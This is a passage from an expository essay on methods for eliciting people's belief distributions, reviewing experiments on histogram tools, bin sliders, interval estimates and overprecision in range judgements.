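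One group showed its prediction by placing 100 virtual balls in ten columns, using a simplified Distribution Builder. A second group imagined the new balls lined up from smallest to largest and typed the values of the 1st, 11th, 26th, 50th, 75th, 90th and 100th. Two more groups stated the mean, which one group's question called the "average". The last group gave one value they were 90% certain a single ball would equal or exceed, and another they were 90% certain it would not exceed. These two bounds make an 80% range.

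The researchers could read the same seven values off the drawn histograms. On a ten-point scale, these values were wrong by 0.94 on average, compared with 2.09 for the typed values. Values from the drawings were exactly right 49% of the time, compared with 26% for typed answers. A third of the typed answers were wrong by three or more, compared with 11% of those from the drawings. Even for the mean, a familiar idea, errors were 70% larger when people stated it directly than when it was read off a drawing.

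Some of this was confusion. Only about 40% of the people asked about the seven balls gave values in a possible order. The rest gave at least one ball a lower value than a ball earlier in the line, a mistake that is impossible in a histogram. When Goldstein and Rothschild dropped the impossible answers, the typed values became much more accurate, but their average error was still 26% larger than that of the drawings.

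The widths are the most relevant result for drawn ranges. On average, the 80% ranges read off the histograms contained about 82% of the true distribution. The ranges from the seven-ball questions contained only 48%, and those from people who stated two bounds contained 65% even after the researchers had removed inconsistent answers. People with the same information looked well calibrated or badly overprecise depending on how they answered. Individual histograms typically missed the 80% target by about 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points for uncleaned typed answers.

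Someone who drags a slider's two handles to the ends of an 80% range makes the same judgement as the people who typed two bounds. She sees a bar instead of two boxes, but she still has to find the ends of the range directly, without first laying out everything in between. The histogram's good result is therefore not evidence that the slider works well, even though both are graphical.

It is less clear why drawing helped. Goldstein and Rothschild suggest that people had a fairly accurate picture in mind and distorted it when they had to express it as statistics. They also consider whether the histogram tool corrected a bad picture, as a spelling checker hides poor spelling, but they doubt that this could improve ten separate measures. Perhaps having to place 100 balls also makes people search their memory for extreme values instead of stopping near the middle.

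An order effect supports their preferred explanation. Each distribution appeared in one of two random orders, which should make no difference to a prediction about a new sample. The average typed answer differed by 1.2 points between the two orders, but the average drawn answer differed by only 0.4. If the order had distorted people's memories, it should have affected both methods about equally. However, the drawing task had an advantage that it would lack elsewhere, because people had just watched 100 balls go by and the tool let them place 100 balls. People don't learn about dementia in assisted-living centres, for example, by seeing residents one at a time in quick succession.

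### The Distribution Builder against bin sliders

Hu and Simmons compared the Distribution Builder with bin sliders in ten preregistered experiments with 14,553 participants. Most of the experiments used memory tasks like the one with the ping-pong balls.

In Study 1, 1,276 people saw 50 numbers in quick succession and then reproduced them with one of the two tools, using seven bins. *What Is The Best Way to Elicit Belief Distributions?* (Hu and Simmons, 2020), a poster on the early experiments, reports that the numbers were the fuel economy of 50 cars. To measure error, the researchers took the difference between the number of cars a person put in each bin and the correct number, and averaged it over the bins. The last column shows the error of a flat response, which has the same number in every bin.

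| True shape | Distribution Builder | Bin sliders | Flat response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 2.85 | 3.16 | 4.73 |
| Left-skewed (mostly high values) | 3.43 | 3.66 | 4.16 |
| Right-skewed (mostly low values) | 3.43 | 3.16 | 4.16 |

An error of 2.85 means that about 10 of the 50 cars were in the wrong bin, and an error of 3.16 means about 11. The difference within each row could be due to chance (*p*-values from 0.06 to 0.23). The sliders did better for right-skewed targets and worse for the others, and this pattern is less likely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.019).

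The Distribution Builder's advantage held up fairly well in later experiments, but the exception for right-skewed targets did not. In Study 2, 974 people used both tools, one after the other, on the same numbers. The sliders were again worse for left-skewed targets (2.97 to 2.68) and very slightly better for right-skewed ones (2.45 to 2.51). In Study 3, 1,588 people used the tools on different sets of numbers, and the Distribution Builder was more accurate for both shapes. It was also more accurate in Study 5, where 1,536 people recalled the COVID testing rates of 20 US states. In Study 6, 1,905 people saw heart rates or running times, and the Distribution Builder was more accurate whether the researchers presented them as such or as random numbers.

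Practice mattered about as much as the choice of tool. In Study 2, people who used the sliders first had an error 0.39 higher with the sliders than with the Distribution Builder. Those who used the Distribution Builder first did slightly better with the sliders. Averaging over both orders removes the effect of practice from the comparison, but a researcher who uses a tool only once gets answers from people who haven't practised.

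These gaps are small compared with the errors people made with both tools. In Study 1, the choice of tool changed the average error by roughly a tenth. For judging whether histograms are trustworthy, the 10 cars out of 50 that people misplaced with the better tool probably matter more than the difference between the tools.

Hu and Simmons also report the average spread and skew of what people drew. In Study 1, the average standard deviation was within 7% of the correct one for every shape and both tools, but people made lopsided shapes too symmetric. The right-skewed target had a skewness of 0.62, where zero is symmetric, and people drew an average of 0.25 with the Distribution Builder and 0.34 with the sliders. For the left-skewed target, they drew about half of the true skew.

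This may support the use of tools that record only a width. It is hard to say whether the skew was lost in memory or in the drawing.

### Starting with the lowest bin

Hu and Simmons think the sliders do worse partly because of where people begin. In one supplementary experiment with left-skewed heart rates, 57% of slider users touched the lowest bin first, compared with 42% of Distribution Builder users. Slider users also tended to put too much in the lowest bins. This bias makes their answers less accurate when most of the true values are high, but it can make them more accurate when most are low, which would explain why the sliders sometimes did better for right-skewed targets.

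If that is right, the position of the bars on the screen matters, not the distribution of the underlying quantity. To separate the two, Study 4, with 1,573 people, used bins of unequal width to make a symmetric distribution look right-skewed on the screen and a right-skewed one look symmetric. The sliders' small advantage followed the apparent shape, not the actual one. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, but the overall pattern was (*p* = 0.009).

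Study 10 tested the explanation more directly. Almost 1,800 people saw danceability scores for 50 songs, and some of the slider users then got a list of bins that ran from highest to lowest. If people overfill the first bins in a list, reversing the order should push their answers up and make the sliders worse for right-skewed targets instead of left-skewed ones.

Reversing the list of sliders made people's answers more accurate on average for left-skewed scores and less accurate for right-skewed ones. The researchers measured the largest gap between the cumulative curve that a person drew and the true one, so a gap of 0.20 means that the curve was 20 percentage points too high or too low at its least accurate point. For left-skewed scores, the average gap was 0.22 with regular sliders, 0.18 with reversed sliders and 0.19 with the Distribution Builder. For right-skewed scores, the corresponding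 gaps were 0.20, 0.23 and 0.20. Reversing the list also raised the average mean that people drew, from 76.4 to 77.7 for left-skewed scores (the true mean was 79) and from 68.9 to 69.9 for right-skewed ones (the true mean was 67).

This is strong evidence that the order of the bins changes the answer, though a shift of about one point is small compared with the true standard deviation of 7.5. It is weaker evidence about the cause, since people might overfill the first bin either because they begin there or because it draws their attention.

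A failed attempt to fix the problem supports the idea that the starting point itself matters. In another supplementary experiment, Hu and Simmons had some of the 1,183 participants pick the bin they thought contained the most numbers, and told them to start there. Most complied, about 86% with the Distribution Builder and 80% with the sliders. But the instruction increased the average error, from 2.95 to 3.56 with the sliders and from 2.71 to 3.36 with the Distribution Builder. People put 34% of the numbers in their fullest bin, compared with 26% without the instruction, when the right answer was 22%. People seem to overfill whichever bin they start with, even with a tool that usually does better. However, participants given the instruction also had to type a sentence naming the bin before they began, which may have made it more prominent.

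Hu and Simmons tested whether sliders give poor results because people take less care with them, as they may if moving a slider is less work than placing markers one by one. They offered 976 people up to $1 to revise their first answers. If carelessness were the problem, slider users should have improved more than the others, but they improved by the same amount, about 0.10. This brought the revised slider answers level with the first answers from the Distribution Builder, so paying for a revision is useful, but only when the researcher knows the correct answer and can pay for accuracy.

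The lowest-bin effect also appears outside memory tasks. When 2,891 people predicted how others would answer survey questions, those using ordinary bin sliders put 5.6% of their probability in the lowest bin and 54% in the lower half of the range. With the Distribution Builder, the figures were 3.1% and 48%. When people moved each slider up instead of sideways, the results fell between the two. Reversing the bins for a random half of participants would make these biases roughly cancel in a group average, but each person's histogram would still be biased.

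### How good is a flat response?

A flat response, which puts the same number in every bin, requires no knowledge, yet it is sometimes more accurate than people's own responses. In Study 1, the average error with the Distribution Builder was 60% of the flat response's for symmetric targets and 82% for both skewed ones. In Study 2, slider users with a left-skewed target did worse than a flat response. In Study 5, where the true distribution of testing rates was symmetric, people's errors with either tool were more than twice those of a flat response.

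Participants may still have learned something, because the symmetric target in Study 5 was nearly flat. Putting four of the 20 states in each of the five bins would have been wrong by less than one state per bin, and almost anyone who tried to draw a shape would have had a larger error.

The error measure also penalizes near misses heavily, because it doesn't account for how far away the right bin is. Suppose the true counts in seven bins are 1, 5, 10, 18, 10, 5 and 1. A man who remembers this shape almost perfectly, but places it one bin too high, might enter 1, 1, 5, 10, 18, 10 and 5. His average error is 4.86, while a flat response has a lower error of 4.73, even though it has no peak and his histogram has a clear one close to the right place.

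The cumulative measure from Study 10 counts a small shift as a smaller error than a large one. Hu and Simmons also applied it to the other memory experiments and reached nearly the same conclusions about the two tools, so the first measure's heavier penalty for small shifts doesn't explain the Distribution Builder's advantage. In Study 1, someone who put all 50 cars in the correct peak would have had an error of 9 to 10, about three times the error people actually made.

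### Could software undo the distortion?

If people distort shapes in a regular way, software could in principle apply the opposite distortion and recover what they meant. In 2023, Yang, Hedayati and Kay tried something similar in *Subjective Probability Correction for Uncertainty Representations*, but they corrected the forecasts people saw rather than the distributions people reported.

They showed 306 Americans hypothetical forecasts for Senate elections, as text or as histograms, and had them place bets. From the bets, they worked out the probability on which people seemed to be acting. Their model of the distortion is a straight line once both probabilities are on the right scale:

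Φ⁻¹(*s*) = *a* + *b*Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Here *p* is the probability in the forecast, *s* is the probability people act on, and Φ⁻¹ again turns a probability into standard deviations from the centre of a normal curve. The intercept *a* represents a tendency to treat every such event as more or less likely than it is. A slope *b* above 1 pushes people's probabilities towards 0 or 100%. In the paper's illustration, people who see a 28% chance of winning act as if it were 11%. The forecaster would have to show them 37% for them to act on 28%.

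In a second experiment, the researchers showed 603 people forecasts adjusted in this way. The average gap between the probabilities people acted on and the true ones fell from 0.13 to 0.054 for text (about 60%) and from 0.092 to 0.064 for histograms (about 30%). The adjustment corrected the intercept but only part of the distortion in the slope. So one formula for everybody can remove a good part of the error on average, at least for one kind of question and one kind of display.

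The same equation could run backwards on a reported distribution. Suppose a man reports a normal curve with mean *m′* and standard deviation *σ′*, and the equation describes how he distorts the probability of exceeding each value. The curve he has in mind is then also normal, with

*σ* = *bσ′* and *m* = *m′* − *aσ′*.

If *b* is 1.3 and *a* is zero, a reported standard deviation of 5.1 becomes 6.6. To find *a* and *b* for a reporting tool, a researcher needs a task in which they know what people believe.

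Copying tasks come closest to a test with a known correct shape, because the person can see the shape they are meant to reproduce. A correction based on copying data would remove consistent input errors, such as those caused by a tool that makes everyone's curves slightly too narrow, but not errors that appear only when people have no shape to copy.

Correcting people's answers is riskier in memory tasks. People in Study 1 drew about half of the skew they had seen, so software could roughly double the skew in everyone's histogram to bring the results closer to the cars' actual fuel economy. But if someone remembered a symmetric shape, the correction would attribute to her a belief she never had, even though it made her answer a better estimate of fuel economy.

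The distortions that Hu and Simmons found also vary too much for a single formula to correct. They depend on the order of the bins, how the shape looks on the screen and whether the person has already used another tool, and they differ from person to person. A correction that moved probability out of the lowest bin would be wrong for many of the 43% of slider users who started somewhere else. Software can record every click, so it could apply a separate correction for each starting bin, but the evidence so far supports only rough estimates of how large those corrections should be.

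### From 50 cars to one's own uncertainty

In most of these experiments, people reproduced frequencies, which is not the same as reporting how unsure they are. A participant whose best guess is that 10 of the 50 cars had poor fuel economy enters 10 whether they are certain of that number or have almost no idea, so the histogram doesn't show how much they doubt their memory.

The dementia question is about that doubt. The woman with the slider has to judge how wide a range her limited knowledge deserves, not describe how dementia rates vary between centres. Someone could be very bad at this despite being very good at redrawing samples. In the ping-pong task, redrawing the sample and reporting a belief should give the same answer, because a person who has watched 100 balls, 20 of them 7s, and trusts her memory should have about 20% credence that the next ball is a 7.

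Building a distribution may change the belief it is meant to record. In *The Psychology of Belief Distributions*, Hu (2024) found that building one made people more overconfident about their predictions in several domains, because they spread the probability in ways that supported what they already thought. A test that asks people to reproduce a sample of cars from memory would probably miss this effect, because they have no favourite answer to defend.

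Crosetto and de Haan also asked their workers for their own beliefs about the highest temperature in New York City on the coming Fourth of July. The question had 31 bins, most of them two degrees wide. About 8.5% of people with bin sliders and 6.7% of those with text boxes put all of their probability in a single bin. Nobody did so with Click-and-Drag or Distribution. Some people probably stopped after one bin because filling in 31 was tedious. The date was two weeks away, and it is hard to believe that one slider user in twelve was certain of the temperature to within two degrees.

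The Distribution Builder and the sliders were harder to compare in Study 7 by Hu and Simmons, because the answers were less extreme. They asked 1,564 people four questions, such as a person's age or the length of a walk, and scored each person by the probability they put in the correct bin. When that bin was in the middle of the range, the averages were 29.0% with the Distribution Builder and 26.5% with the sliders. When it was near the bottom, they were 33.1% and 31.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

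But the correct answer didn't determine what percentage a person should report for it. If someone is 20% confident in the correct bin, a tool that records 29% misrepresents that belief but scores better than one that records 20%. For three of the four questions with the answer in the middle, slider users' distributions were also 8 to 10% wider on average than the other group's. Hu and Simmons had assigned the tools at random, so the two groups should have been about equally unsure beforehand. At least one tool must therefore have changed how unsure people were or recorded it wrongly, and the true answers can't show which. In Studies 8 and 9, Hu and Simmons instead compared each distribution with the same person's stated confidence.

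## Tests that ask for a range and then for its probability

A researcher can check a drawn range against the person's stated confidence by asking one more question. After the woman sets her handles at 15% and 33%, the researcher can ask how likely she thinks it is that the true percentage lies between them. If she says 95%, her answer matches the coverage the software assumed. If she says 50%, the curve the software recorded is only about a third as wide as her answer implies.

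A person asked for a range starts with a probability, such as 90%, and looks for endpoints that match it. When she is then asked how likely the range is to contain the true value, she starts with the endpoints and looks for the probability. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) gives the example of a customer who wants a banker's view of next year's interest rate. The customer can ask for a range that is likely to contain the rate, or can suggest a range and ask how likely it is to contain the rate. If the banker reports the same belief without error both times, the two answers will be consistent.

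People's ranges are usually inconsistent with the probabilities they give. Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999) compared ranges that people produced with the probabilities they gave for one-sided statements, such as that Burma's population exceeds 75 million. The probabilities were fairly realistic, but the ranges were much too narrow. However, Hansson and colleagues point out that a one-sided statement concerns one tail of the belief distribution, while a range involves both. In a cleaner test, people judge the probability that a range contains the true value.

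### Judging other people's ranges

Hansson and colleagues ran this test with 40 students. Twenty of them each gave 120 ranges for the populations of randomly chosen countries, 40 at each of three confidence levels (50%, 75% and 100%). Each of the other twenty then saw all 120 ranges from one of these students, without the confidence levels, and judged how likely each range was to contain the true population.

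The judges' average probability was about 10 percentage points higher than the hit rate, the share of ranges that contained the true value. The producers were significantly more overconfident (*p* = 0.004). Both overconfidence scores subtract the same hit rate, so the difference between them equals the gap between the confidence that the researchers asked the producers for and the probability that the judges gave. On average, then, the judges thought the ranges less likely to contain the true value than the producers' instructions required.

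The judges then produced their own ranges for the same countries, and they too became more overconfident (*p* = 0.002). The same people did both tasks, so the increase can't be explained by the judges being more cautious by nature. However, the ranges each student produced were different from the ones they had judged. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) reports two further experiments in which overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged ranges instead of producing them.

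These results are weaker evidence of misrepresentation than they look, because other people can reasonably doubt a range that matches its maker's belief perfectly. Suppose a man's belief is a normal curve and he gives the central range that contains 90% of it. A woman who is equally unsure, but whose best guess is one standard deviation higher, should give his range a probability of 74%. Her figure is lower because they disagree about the centre, not because he drew the range too narrowly.

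People also seem to expect other people's 90% ranges to contain the answer less than 90% of the time. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) had 136 students predict how often such ranges would contain the answer. The questions all had percentages as answers, like the one about dementia. The students expected about 75% of the ranges to succeed when the people giving them knew the subject well, and 48% when they didn't.

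### Judging one's own range

To find out whether a range misrepresents what a person believes, researchers have to ask that person how likely the range is to contain the true value. *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain* (Teigen and Jørgensen, 2005) reports five experiments on ranges for general-knowledge questions. According to *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* (Rinne and Mazzocco, 2013), participants gave a range for a quantity such as the population of Spain, aiming for 90% confidence, and later estimated that their ranges would contain the true value far less than 90% of the time. Teigen and Jørgensen found that people's confidence in their 90% ranges could be 50% or less.

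Neither a difference in knowledge between two people nor the true answer can explain this gap. Other researchers have asked people to estimate how many of their own ranges contain the answer. McKenzie and colleagues review these studies and report that the estimates consistently fall between the confidence level people were aiming for and their actual hit rate.

The 50% may not be what people believed when they gave the range. The question may raise doubts or bring to mind facts they hadn't considered, and some people may say 50% because they have no idea. But other evidence against the ranges doesn't depend on the later answers. Teigen and Jørgensen found that people gave ranges of about the same width whether the instructions asked for high or low confidence, in numbers or in words. The same range can't contain both 50% and 90% of one belief distribution, so it must contain the wrong share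 for at least one of the instructions.

The students in the experiment by Hansson and colleagues did give wider ranges at higher confidence levels. Each student worked at all three levels, one after another, which may have reminded them that a 100% range should be wider than a 50% one. Even when people adjust their ranges to the stated level, they may not adjust them enough. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* cites a 2007 study by Budescu and Du in which 90% ranges were too narrow given people's accuracy, 70% ranges were about right and 50% ranges were too wide.

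### Do people narrow their ranges to be informative?

One explanation is that people know their ranges are too narrow for the stated probability but prefer to say something useful. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster proposed that people trade off accuracy against informativeness when they make estimates. In one of their studies, people saw two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the correct number was 159. About 90% thought the first was better, although only the second contained the correct number.

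If people who give estimates know that others have this preference, they may avoid very wide ranges even when a researcher asks for them. The preference can conflict severely with the researcher's request. In a later paper, *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) calculated that people's 95% ranges would have to be a median of 17 times as wide to contain the answer 95% of the time. For someone who thinks the US population is between 200 and 260 million, that would mean a range from below zero to 740 million.

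In *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) noted that this wasn't direct evidence for the trade-off, because people might have believed their narrow ranges were wide enough. They proposed that people have two minimum standards, one for confidence and one for informativeness. For example, someone who doesn't know when Disney's *Snow White* came out may need to say "between 1880 and 1970" to be 80% sure of being right. That answer is so vague that she may prefer a narrower one she doesn't really trust.

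Their experiments supported this. Participants could make their answers as vague as they liked, yet they often gave answers that fell short of the confidence standard, particularly when they knew little about the subject. When "don't know" was an option, people could use it to avoid the conflict. Sliders usually lack this option, although the dementia slider's instruction to choose 0 to 100% for a pure guess comes close.

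*The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an online essay, defends people's preference for narrow ranges as sensible. Someone asked when they will arrive for dinner says "5:30ish", not "between 5 and 8". A reader replied that nobody expects a 90% range in daily life, and that people only have to widen their ranges when someone specifically asks for one. This is a good objection to calling people's narrow test answers correct, but a habit from conversation can still explain the errors.

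Cevolani and Coraci, in *Overconfidence as Truth Approximation*, try to formalise the defence. They score a range by how close its values are to the truth on average, and use simulations to find the range with the best expected score. If every whole number from 1 to 100 is equally likely, the middle 20% of the scale has an expected score of 0.75 and the middle 90% has one of 0.68, so giving the narrower range scores modestly better.

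Their other simulation is less convincing. It represents a person's belief as a normal curve centred on 30 with a standard deviation of 1. They count 29 to 33 as a 5% range because it covers five of the 100 possible values, but someone with that belief should be about 94% confident that the answer lies in that range. The range scores well because the person knows a lot. That doesn't give anyone a reason to report a range with less coverage than a researcher asked for.

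There is also evidence against the social part of the account. If people narrow their ranges for the benefit of an audience, changing the audience or its needs should change the width. In *Predicting Overprecision in Range Estimation*, Kaesler, Welsh and Semmler (2016) cite unpublished work by Haran, Radzevick and Moore in which attempts to change the audience or its needs had no effect on overprecision. People might still narrow their ranges because they themselves dislike vague answers.

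### Do people mistake a few cases for all of them?

In *The naïve intuitive statistician*, Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007) propose a naive sampling model in which people accurately describe the few cases they can recall but treat those cases as if they were the whole population. This explanation doesn't require people to withhold anything.

Suppose a researcher asks a man for a range that is certain to contain the population of Burma. The man recalls the populations of four other Asian countries and gives a range from the smallest to the largest. All four populations fall within this range, so he sees no reason to widen it.

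Now add Burma to the four countries he recalled. If all five are random draws from the same population, each has a one in five chance of being the smallest and a one in five chance of being the largest. Burma is outside his range only in those two cases. With *n* recalled cases, the average coverage is therefore

1 − 2/(*n* + 1) = (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1).

A range that spans four recalled cases contains on average (4 − 1)/(4 + 1), or 60%, of the population. For three cases the average is 50%, which matches the simulations by Hansson and colleagues, where "100%" ranges based on three countries contained about half of the true values. A person would need to recall 39 cases for the average to reach 95%.

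Narrower ranges have the same problem. In the simulations, ranges meant to contain the middle 50% of the population contained only 34% when based on four cases. Small samples tend to be less spread out than the population, and their centre is often far from the population's centre.

When the man judges the probability of a range instead, he counts how many of the cases he recalls fall inside it. If two out of four do, he says 50%. His answer can be badly wrong for any particular range, but the errors roughly cancel over many ranges, because a case he recalls is about as likely to fall inside a range as a random case from the population. The model can therefore explain why people are overconfident when they produce ranges but fairly realistic when they judge them.

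The model is less successful at explaining how people judge their own ranges. If the man thinks of the same four countries, all of them are still inside his range and he should say 100%. Hansson and colleagues similarly note that the difference between producing and judging ranges would vanish if both of their groups recalled the same cases. So to explain the results of Teigen and Jørgensen, the model has to assume that people recall at least some new cases when they judge. The man would say 60% on average if all four cases were new, and something between 60% and 100% if only some were, which fits the pattern in the studies that McKenzie and colleagues review.

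If people narrow their ranges to be informative, the man was less sure than his range suggested, and a curve that software fits to it misrepresents his belief. Under the naive sampling model, the range may match what he believed when he drew it, since it included every case he had in mind. In that case, his belief itself was too narrow, and it changed when the next question made him think of other countries.

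Kaesler and colleagues tried to test the explanations against each other. They asked 49 people for 80% ranges on 20 general-knowledge questions and measured their short-term memory and their need for cognitive closure, the desire for a definite answer over continued uncertainty. Better short-term memory should lead to wider ranges if people rely on the cases they can keep in mind, while a greater need for closure should lead to narrower ranges if people dislike vague answers.

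People with a greater need for closure gave narrower ranges (a correlation of 0.40). The correlation for memory was −0.27 and not statistically significant, and the researchers describe it as the opposite of what the sampling model predicts. That seems to be a mistake, because they ranked the ranges with 1 as the widest. A negative correlation therefore means that people with better memories gave wider ranges, as the model predicts. With only 49 people, the two correlations are too similar in size to favour either explanation.

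Need for closure doesn't clearly belong to the informativeness account. Kaesler and colleagues acknowledge that people who want a quick answer may stop searching for information too early and so rely on a smaller sample. They also cite a 2008 study by Hansson, Juslin and Winman, in which people learned facts about fictitious companies and then gave ranges. People with better short-term memory were less overprecise in that study, although it used a more complex measure of memory.

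Other evidence supports the idea that people rely on small samples, but it does not always support the details of the model. Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) found in four experiments that people sometimes guess values that they demonstrably know are the least likely. This makes sense if people average a few recalled cases, since the average of a low case and a high one can fall where there are hardly any cases. Such guesses would be odd if people were consulting a complete distribution in memory. However, the experiments tested single guesses, not ranges.

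Kirshner (2024), in *Visual simulation and subjective probability estimation*, had some participants imagine outcomes from a machine that drops balls before they estimated how likely different results were. When the machine produced a fairly flat distribution, people who hadn't been asked to imagine outcomes were well calibrated, but those who had been asked put too much probability near the centre. The effect shrank when people imagined several, more varied outcomes. So thinking of a few cases can make a belief too narrow. But these participants were estimating probabilities, and under the naive sampling model, small samples should hardly bias such estimates.

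Teigen and Jørgensen also found that people gave wider ranges when they answered separate questions about the upper and lower limits. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* suggests that this leads people to retrieve more varied evidence. Under the sampling model, coverage rises only if a person recalls more cases for each limit or deliberately looks for extreme ones. If the man recalls four countries for the lower limit and four different ones for the upper limit, a fifth of the population still lies beyond each limit on average, so the coverage is still 60%.

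The informativeness account explains more simply why people distrust their own ranges, because it doesn't assume that they recall anything new. The sampling model makes more precise predictions, and several have held up. Both processes could occur, perhaps in the same person.

### Ranges with no stated probability

Visual tools often don't tell people what coverage to aim for. In a 1997 paper, Yaniv and Foster compared ranges given with and without a stated probability. Three groups answered the same 42 questions on topics such as history and geography. One group saw several scales for each question, divided into units such as centuries, decades and single years, and marked one segment on the scale of their choice. The researchers told this group to answer as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, and to give an estimate they "felt comfortable with". This is fairly close to drawing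 a range on a screen, except that the available widths were fixed.

| Instruction | People | Typical width | Ranges containing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A range they "felt comfortable with" | 44 | 11.4 | 55% |
| A 95% range | 43 | 13.2 | 43% |
| A best guess, plus or minus the expected error | 44 | 12.9 | 45% |

The differences in width were not statistically significant. The higher hit rate in the first row comes largely from responses using the coarsest scale, which always contained the answer. Without those responses, the hit rate falls to 46%. So people asked for 95% confidence gave similar ranges to people asked for whatever felt comfortable.

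Yaniv and Foster didn't ask either group how confident they were, so their result doesn't show how likely people think a comfortable range is to contain the answer. It's unlikely that both groups felt 95% sure, because people in Teigen and Jørgensen's experiments gave their own 90% ranges much lower probabilities when asked. Teigen and Jørgensen also included ranges with no assigned confidence level, and found less overconfidence for these than for 90% ranges. The simplest interpretation is that people give a range of their usual width whether or not a probability is stated, and don't think it is nearly certain to contain the answer.

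Software that treats a drawn range as the middle 95% of a belief can therefore overstate a person's certainty. If the woman's range of 15% to 33% contains only half of her belief, her curve should carry about as much information as a sample of nine residents, not 82. The survey should then move her best guess to about 41%, not 36%.

Her slider described the range as "almost certainly" containing the answer, and this text was on the screen while she adjusted the handles. She may have noticed that the wording was too strong for the range she had set, and widened it. But relying on this would be risky, because people's ranges hardly changed with verbal confidence levels in Teigen and Jørgensen's experiments. The phrase "plausible alternatives" in the tool for drawing correlations is vaguer still, and nothing in these experiments suggests that people would take it to mean 95%.

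Software could instead assume 50% coverage for everyone, but that would also be a guess. The results of Ackerman and Goldsmith suggest that people who know a subject well may give ranges they really are 90% sure of, while those who know little give ranges they are much less sure of. A single correction would then make some curves too wide and leave others too narrow. The psychologist Jon Baron, quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), says that no mathematical fix for people's ranges will work consistently, but some psychological ones might help a lot.

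One such option is to change the question. Teigen and Jørgensen got wider ranges by asking for "improbable" upper and lower values. Designers could similarly ask people to move each slider handle to a point where they would be surprised if the actual value fell beyond it. That would probably reduce the problem, but interpreting the range would still require guessing what probability people attach to "surprised".

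Asking for the probability once the range is on the screen seems better. But the person still has to state a probability, and the answer may be rough. It also gives only the total probability inside the range. If the woman says that her range has a 50% chance of containing the answer, the other 50% could be split evenly between the two sides of the range or lie almost entirely above 33%.

The shape of a person's belief inside the range is also uncertain. Rinne and Mazzocco gave 194 students ranges for a town's annual rainfall, such as a 95% chance of a total within 12 inches of the average, and asked them about narrower ranges. When the stated probability was high, such as 95%, students more often inferred a flat distribution or a bell curve that was too wide. So a person who agrees that her range has a 95% chance of containing the answer may still have a flatter distribution in mind than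 the curve that software draws through it.

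## Tests that compare two measures of belief in the same people

Asking how likely a range is to contain the true value checks one feature of the recorded curve. A researcher can check more of the curve by measuring the person's belief again with a different method. If both methods record the same belief, their results should match in centre, width and shape.

The two measures should also agree for each person, not only on average. Suppose Anna draws a range 10 points wide with one tool and 30 points wide with another, while Ben does the reverse. The average width is 20 with both tools, but for each person, at least one tool has badly misrepresented what they believe. A high correlation between the two sets of widths isn't enough either. If the second tool makes everyone's range twice as wide, the correlation is perfect, although nobody's two ranges match.

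Comparisons between groups can't detect errors like Anna's and Ben's. In *Touching beliefs*, one group of survey respondents used beans to show how likely they were to have diabetes or to be alive in 20 years, and another used a slider on a touchscreen. The paper reports no significant difference between the groups in the mean, median or spread of the answers. This suggests that switching tools wouldn't change the overall results much, but it could still change many people's answers a lot if those changes cancelled out.

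Kim and colleagues (2019) also varied how they measured belief, using samples, intervals and a "balls and bins" histogram. They found that the choice of method didn't explain why people departed from Bayes' rule after seeing a very large survey. This supports their conclusion about reasoning, but they measured distance from Bayes' rule, not whether one person's shapes matched across methods.

### Histograms and stated confidence

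In Studies 8 and 9 (1,162 and 1,185 people), Hu and Simmons compared each person's histogram with the same person's stated confidence. Each participant used either the Distribution Builder or bin sliders, so the comparison between the tools was between different people. Hu and Simmons report that the Distribution Builder was more accurate by this standard too.

Participants in Study 8 first answered four questions about their own preferences and behaviour, each with two options. For two of these questions, they then built a histogram showing what percentage of all respondents they thought would choose a particular option. They predicted which option would be more popular and said how confident they were. Finally, they decided how much of a $0.20 bonus to bet on their prediction, knowing that a correct prediction would double the amount they bet.

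Suppose a man predicts that most people will choose tea over coffee and says he is 80% confident. His histogram for the percentage choosing tea should have 80% of its probability above the halfway mark. If it has only 60% there, the two measures differ by 20 percentage points.

The experiment in which Hu and Simmons compared horizontal and vertical sliders used the same procedure with 2,891 people. It gives a good idea of how large the gaps are:

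| | Distribution Builder | Horizontal sliders | Vertical sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between histogram and stated confidence | 19.5 points | 22.2 points | 23.4 points |
| Histogram did not favour the predicted option | 20% | 27% | 29% |
| Correlation between histogram's confidence and amount bet | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The Distribution Builder did better than either kind of slider on the first two measures (*p* < 0.001 for each comparison). But switching from horizontal sliders to the Distribution Builder would remove only about an eighth of the average gap.

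It is harder to say how much of the remaining gap arises because the histogram misrepresents people's beliefs. People may round their stated confidence or give it without much thought. If both answers were unbiased but each had random error with a standard deviation of about 17 points, the average gap would also be 19.5 points. To separate random error from a consistent distortion, the researchers would need to ask for at least one of the answers twice.

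The second row of the table is more worrying, because a person who predicts tea but puts most of the probability on coffee has contradicted herself. However, the count includes histograms split exactly in half. Someone who thinks the options are equally popular could produce one of these and then pick an option only because the next question required it.

The low correlations with the bets are the weakest evidence against the histograms. If a person bets *w* cents and thinks her prediction has probability *p* of being correct, her expected gain is

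*w*(2*p* − 1).

This is positive whenever *p* is above 50%. Someone who only wants to maximise her expected winnings should therefore bet all 20 cents whether she is 55% or 95% confident. A more cautious person might bet 8 cents at 70% confidence. The amount people bet depends so much on their attitude to risk that even perfect histograms might not predict it well.

Stated confidence also tests only one point on the belief distribution. A normal curve centred on 55% with a standard deviation of 6 points puts about 80% of the probability above the halfway mark, and so does one centred on 60% with a standard deviation of 12. Both match the man's answer, although the second curve is twice as wide. A tool could therefore pass this test and still get the width of every person's belief distribution wrong.

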